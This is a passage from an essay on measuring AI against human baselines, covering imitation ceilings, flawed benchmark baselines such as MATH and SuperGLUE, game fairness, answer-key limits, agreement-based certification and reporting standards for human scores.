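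### What the proofs refute

Some versions of the ceiling claim are now clearly false, because a system that began by learning from human work can prove theorems that no human had proved. This is true whether the baseline is the average mathematician, the best one alive or the published work of all mathematicians. The Riemann proof involved too much human guidance to establish this on its own, but the October results are better evidence. OpenAI says that most of them came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

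The 2026 proofs don't refute the idea that pure imitation has a ceiling, because companies train their reasoning models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Lean can supply the rewards by checking proofs. Silver and Sutton recommended this kind of training and could reasonably cite the proofs as support.

Some readers will see this as moving the goalposts. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about a "neverending shell game" in which people deny having doubted each new achievement and demand another before they will reconsider. The complaint is fair against anyone who predicted that no AI trained on human data would solve famous open problems and now says that only pure imitation counts. It doesn't apply to Silver and Sutton, who limited their claim to imitation a year before the proofs.

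It is hard even to say what a pure imitator would need in order to prove such theorems. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, and an imitator has an independent 90% chance of choosing a workable step each time. Its chance of completing the proof is

$$0.9^{200}\approx 7\times10^{-10},$$

or about one in 1.4 billion. If training raised the chance per step to 99%, the model would succeed about once in every seven or eight attempts. Lean could pick out the correct proof in both cases. Reinforcement learning might therefore turn a hopeless problem into an easy one without adding a single step that the imitator could never have produced.

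The strange code in the Unique Games proof may be different, in that a model of human work would almost never suggest it, as with AlphaGo's 37th move. Researchers could test this by measuring the probability that a model trained only on human mathematics assigns to the steps that introduce the code. If that probability were tiny but not zero, selection could find the code in principle, but it would need more samples than anyone could generate.

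## How human baselines go wrong and what a comparison should report

METR's timed experts and Epoch AI's teams are among the more carefully documented human baselines, and many published ones are much weaker. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist they drew from measurement research. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

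*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, cites the review for several faults in human baselines. Small samples make the human score noisy, and careless recruitment can skew it. Some researchers shorten the human test to save money, so people and models take different tests. Some researchers report that a model is above the human average without saying how expert those humans were.

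Studies in which people judge machine-written text, as WebGPT's raters did, have similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that 23% of the papers it reviewed omitted the number of judges, and 15% omitted the number of samples judged. None used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many samples a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

### Six students and twenty problems

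MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems. For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave six university students one hour to solve 20 of the problems, calculating by hand (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021).

| Student | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Doctoral student in computer science who does not especially like mathematics | 8 (40%) |
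| Student with no strong feelings about mathematics | 13 (65%) |
| Two students who like mathematics | 14 and 15 (70% and 75%) |
| Student who attended the US olympiad several times | 18 (90%) |
| Three-time gold medallist at the international olympiad | 18 (90%) |

A model that scored 45% would score higher than a doctoral student but lower than five students out of six. Any score between 40% and 90% is above one of the two best-known baselines for this benchmark and below the other, so a model in that range could count as above or below human level. The choice of baseline made no difference in 2021, because the best model in the original paper scored only 6.9%. Models have since risen through that range and passed both baselines.

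Neither figure is precise. With only 20 problems, a score of 90% is compatible with a true success rate from about 70% to 97%. Both of the gold medallist's mistakes were arithmetic slips, so a calculator might have raised the score to 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that experts could in theory reach 100% with enough time.

Researchers disagree about who should take such tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. On MATH, such a group would probably score below the doctoral student. It would be a sensible baseline for comparing a model with people in general, but a poor one for the ceiling claim, since most of those adults have never written a solution to a competition problem. The mathematics benchmark *Soohak* (2026) instead reports on several human teams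 and describes each team's background, including a team of five researchers with doctorates and another with two olympiad gold medallists.

### How people lost at SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE, released in 2019, is a set of ten tests of English language understanding. By 2023, the human baseline had dropped to eighth place on its leaderboard, and the best systems beat it on six of the ten tests. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how the benchmark's creators had arrived at the human scores. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

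| Test | Humans | Best system | Questions the humans answered | How the human score was calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 | majority vote of five |
| MultiRC: judging possible answers about a paragraph | 81.8 | 89.6 | all 166 | majority vote of four |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 | average of individual scores |

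The human score on BoolQ comes from only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about six points either way, and the system's 3.4-point lead is well within that. The human scores were also calculated differently across tasks. On BoolQ and MultiRC, a vote could cancel out one person's mistakes, while on WiC every mistake counted. People still beat the systems on WiC and lost on the other two.

The MultiRC result has a different problem, an inconsistent answer key. One question asks what affects a change in an object's motion, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader can't get both right, but a system trained on similar data can pick up the habits of the people who wrote the key. Tedeschi and colleagues also suspect that low pay lowered the human scores. Workers on another test, ReCoRD, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, but nobody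 reported what the MultiRC annotators earned.

At a conference in Copenhagen, the researchers asked 25 participants to answer six WiC questions. By their published counts, the majority agreed with the answer key on only three of the six, and individual answers matched it 52% of the time, about as often as coin flips would. Six questions are too few to estimate the error rate of the whole test, and these may have been unusually debatable. But an earlier study of SuperGLUE's predecessor, GLUE, also suggests that debatable questions lower people's scores relative to the systems'. On questions where all five annotators agreed, the comparison shifted by more than three points on average in people's favour. On some tests, the systems did worse on these questions than on the full set.

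Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not show that the systems were superhuman or that people were still ahead. Their criticism concerns specialised systems that are now obsolete. Today's models are far more capable, but that doesn't make a human score based on 100 questions any more reliable.

### Seven ways a game can be unequal

Games avoid the problem of faulty answer keys because the rules determine who wins, but the players may still compete under very different conditions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven kinds of fairness.

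| Kind of fairness | What has to be equal | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | what each side can see | DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar at first saw all the visible parts of the map at once, while people have to move a camera |
| Output | actions and reaction speed | OpenAI's Dota 2 bots picked exact targets, while people use a mouse |
| Experience | amount of practice | AlphaGo's networks learned from millions of games |
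| Knowledge | reference material | IBM's chess computer Deep Blue consulted a database of openings |
| Compute | calculating power | Go programs simulate continuations, while people may not use a spare board |
| Psychology | emotion and fatigue | Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, could get tired or afraid |
| Common sense | general knowledge | people can guess that coins are good and fire is bad |

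The last of these usually favours people. The others can matter a lot, though single matches rarely show how much. AlphaStar beat two professional players in private. Its developers then made it move the game camera as people do, and it lost a live match to one of them. The camera change may have caused the loss, but one match is weak evidence.

OpenAI's bots won 99.4% of their competitive games over four days of public play, yet one human team beat them ten times in a row. The bots were far better than their average opponent but not reliably better than the best one.

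Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest would need a machine that is essentially human. That seems right, but testing the ceiling claim doesn't require complete fairness. If researchers state the conditions of the contest, readers can decide whether an advantage matters. A superhuman reaction time may explain a win at Dota 2 even if the machine's strategy is no better than a person's, but it would hardly help in Go.

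### When people write the answer key

Many tests outside games treat human answers as correct by definition. No model can score above the people who wrote the key, because matching them is the most it can do. In general,

$$\text{measured score}=P(\text{model and key both right})+P(\text{model repeats the key's error}).$$

Suppose the answer key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 100 questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, because the test counts its correct answers to those 100 questions as errors. A person who shares the key's mistake on 50 of them and gets every other question right scores 95%, and so seems to beat a perfect model by five points. A model that had learned to copy the key's writers exactly, mistakes included, would score 100%.

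Such a test caps the measured score at human level, whatever the model can do. Researchers need some other standard to see an imitator surpass its demonstrators. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) mentions an early case from psychology, Lewis Goldberg's 1970 finding that a simple model trained to mimic experts' predictions could outperform the experts. If he had scored the model by how well it matched those predictions, the experts would have been perfect by definition.

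### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Xu and colleagues propose a way to show that a model is better than the average human annotator even when nobody knows the right answers. They estimate the highest accuracy the annotators could have and the lowest the model could have, then check whether the model's minimum is above the annotators' maximum.

The human limit comes from how often annotators agree. If two people are each right with probability $p$, independently of each other, they are both right with probability $p^2$, so they must agree at least that often. Two people who agree on 81% of questions can therefore be right at most 90% of the time. The argument also works if one person being right makes the other more likely to be right. For $K$ annotators, where $\ell_i$ is the answer of annotator $i$, the limit is

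$$\text{average accuracy}\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}.$$

The sum includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%, so the limit is somewhat higher than it needs to be. If every pair among five annotators agrees on 81% of questions, the formula gives $\sqrt{(5+20\times0.81)/25}$, or about 92%.

The researchers use the model's agreement with the annotators' majority answer as a lower bound on its accuracy. They assume that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the majority's error. Under this assumption, agreement understates accuracy because the model corrects the majority more often than it repeats its errors. A model that agrees with the majority on 93% of questions is therefore right on at least 93% of them, while the average annotator is right on at most 92%.

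The method worked on SNLI, a test in which five annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average annotator could be right at most 90.4% of the time, and a 2020 model called SemBERT was right at least 91.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues calculate their confidence in this result from a lower estimate of the annotators' limit, 87.9%, which leaves out each annotator's agreement with themselves. With that estimate and 10,000 questions, they are more than 99.9% confident that SemBERT beats the average annotator, provided the assumptions hold. With the 90.4% limit, the same formula gives a confidence of only about 70%.

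The second assumption is likely to fail for the models that the ceiling claim is about. A model that perfectly copied the majority answer would agree with it 100% of the time, so the method would rate the model as flawless even if the majority was wrong on a tenth of the questions. Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where the right answers were known, and found that they held. But the image models in that check seem to have learned from computer-generated pictures with known contents, so they had no human errors to copy. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliable answers to test the assumptions on each new task.

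Even a sound certificate would cover only the average annotator, not the best one. A model that imitates the annotators exactly can tie with their average without correcting any of their errors.

### When the experts' answers were wrong

Experts can also recheck the answer key wherever a strong model disagrees with it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, and they estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

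Astra's score was initially lower because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they reviewed those answers with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found a subtle error in the expert's solution each time, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Without this review, Astra would have lost points for correct answers.

Rechecking only the disagreements can favour the model, because it can raise the model's score but never lower it. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed. That probably happened rarely, since the answers were mostly numbers that nobody could guess, and different errors seldom lead to the same number. To check, the experts could also recheck a random sample of the answers that matched.

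Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents can calculate as well as world experts. The corrections support this, but the study had no separate human baseline. If "several" means four, the experts' original answers would have scored 92%, against 98% for Astra. Those experts had large advantages over someone seeing the problem for the first time. Many had adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, and some had used AI tools. But they were supplying problems, and might have checked their work more carefully if they were being scored. A proper baseline would need a second specialist to attempt each problem with the same tools.

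### Measuring people who work with AI

Some researchers think contests between people and machines are the wrong test. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks steer development, so tests that reward beating people encourage companies to build systems that replace people. Such tests also overlook skills that matter in joint work, such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. *Position: AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) makes a similar case for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together.

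Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first stage, then refine the system with simulated users and test it with real users before release. They concede that tests with people are slow and expensive, and that simulated users miss much of the variety and fatigue of real ones.

Measuring the benefit of human–AI teamwork can take a much larger sample than comparing people with AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which people alone were right 80.6% of the time, AI alone 87.7% and human–AI hybrids 89.3%. From these results, the paper calculates that 250 questions would be enough to detect the difference between people and AI, but detecting the hybrids' lead over AI would take 1,500.

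People add more to AI's performance on some tasks. In *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, AI alone solved almost none of the tasks, professionals alone solved 17% to 20%, and professionals with AI solved 30% to 33%. But the researchers designed the tasks to be nearly impossible for AI alone, so the result can't show how much people add to AI in ordinary programming.

As models improve, their users find it harder to add anything. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$, and its user corrects a share $f$ of its wrong answers but spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. Together they are right with probability $a(1-s)+(1-a)f$, which is better than the model alone only if

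$$\frac fs>\frac a{1-a}.$$

To match the accuracy of a model that is right 87.7% of the time, a user revising its answers must correct wrong ones at more than seven times the rate at which they change right ones to wrong. For Astra, which is right 98% of the time, the required ratio is 49.

If the baseline is people working with the model's help, the ceiling claim means that a model cannot do better than the people who use it. This would be true of any model whose user always knew when to trust it, because the user could submit the model's answer whenever it was right. The claim would then hold for a model trained by reinforcement learning as much as for a pure imitator, so it would no longer be about imitation. If the model did better than the person using it, that would show only that the person had made its answers worse.

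### What to publish with a human score

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts on their standard for what a developer should publish. At a minimum, a report with a human baseline should include the number of participants, their qualifications and their scores. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited the participants, how uncertain the scores are and how the human test differed from the model's. The standard also requires developers to describe how they elicited the human performance. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

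Their example answer describes 15 fictional biologists with a mean score of 62% and a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 68% would be above the experts' mean but inside the interval. Halving the interval's width would take about 60 experts, which may be more than a developer can find in a narrow field. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading AI models with the standard and found that they differed noticeably from it.

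A company advertising a model's ability benefits from a weak human baseline, which makes the model look impressive. In safety tests, a company can instead be tempted to make the baseline too strong, because that supports an argument that its model is too weak to help build a biological weapon.

The ceiling claim requires some further details that a general reporting standard may not ask for.

| What to publish | What readers could then work out | Where it was missing |
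|---|---|---|
| Each person's result on each question | the average, the best person, the best per question and the pooled score | WebGPT |
| Whether the participants' work was in the training data | whether the model beat its demonstrators or other people | the AtCoder finals |
| Attempts, time and cost on both sides | how a matched expert compares | OpenAI's entries at AtCoder |
| The model's score after imitation alone | how much selection and reinforcement learning added | GDPval |
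| Who wrote the answer key, and which answers anyone rechecked | whether the test could recognise a better answer than the key's | SuperGLUE |

Tedeschi and colleagues also ask researchers to publish each annotator's answers, so that others can calculate the scores of the best and worst annotators. This takes little extra work, since researchers already have the data. In a test of dangerous biology, though, some details could help an attacker. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the report.
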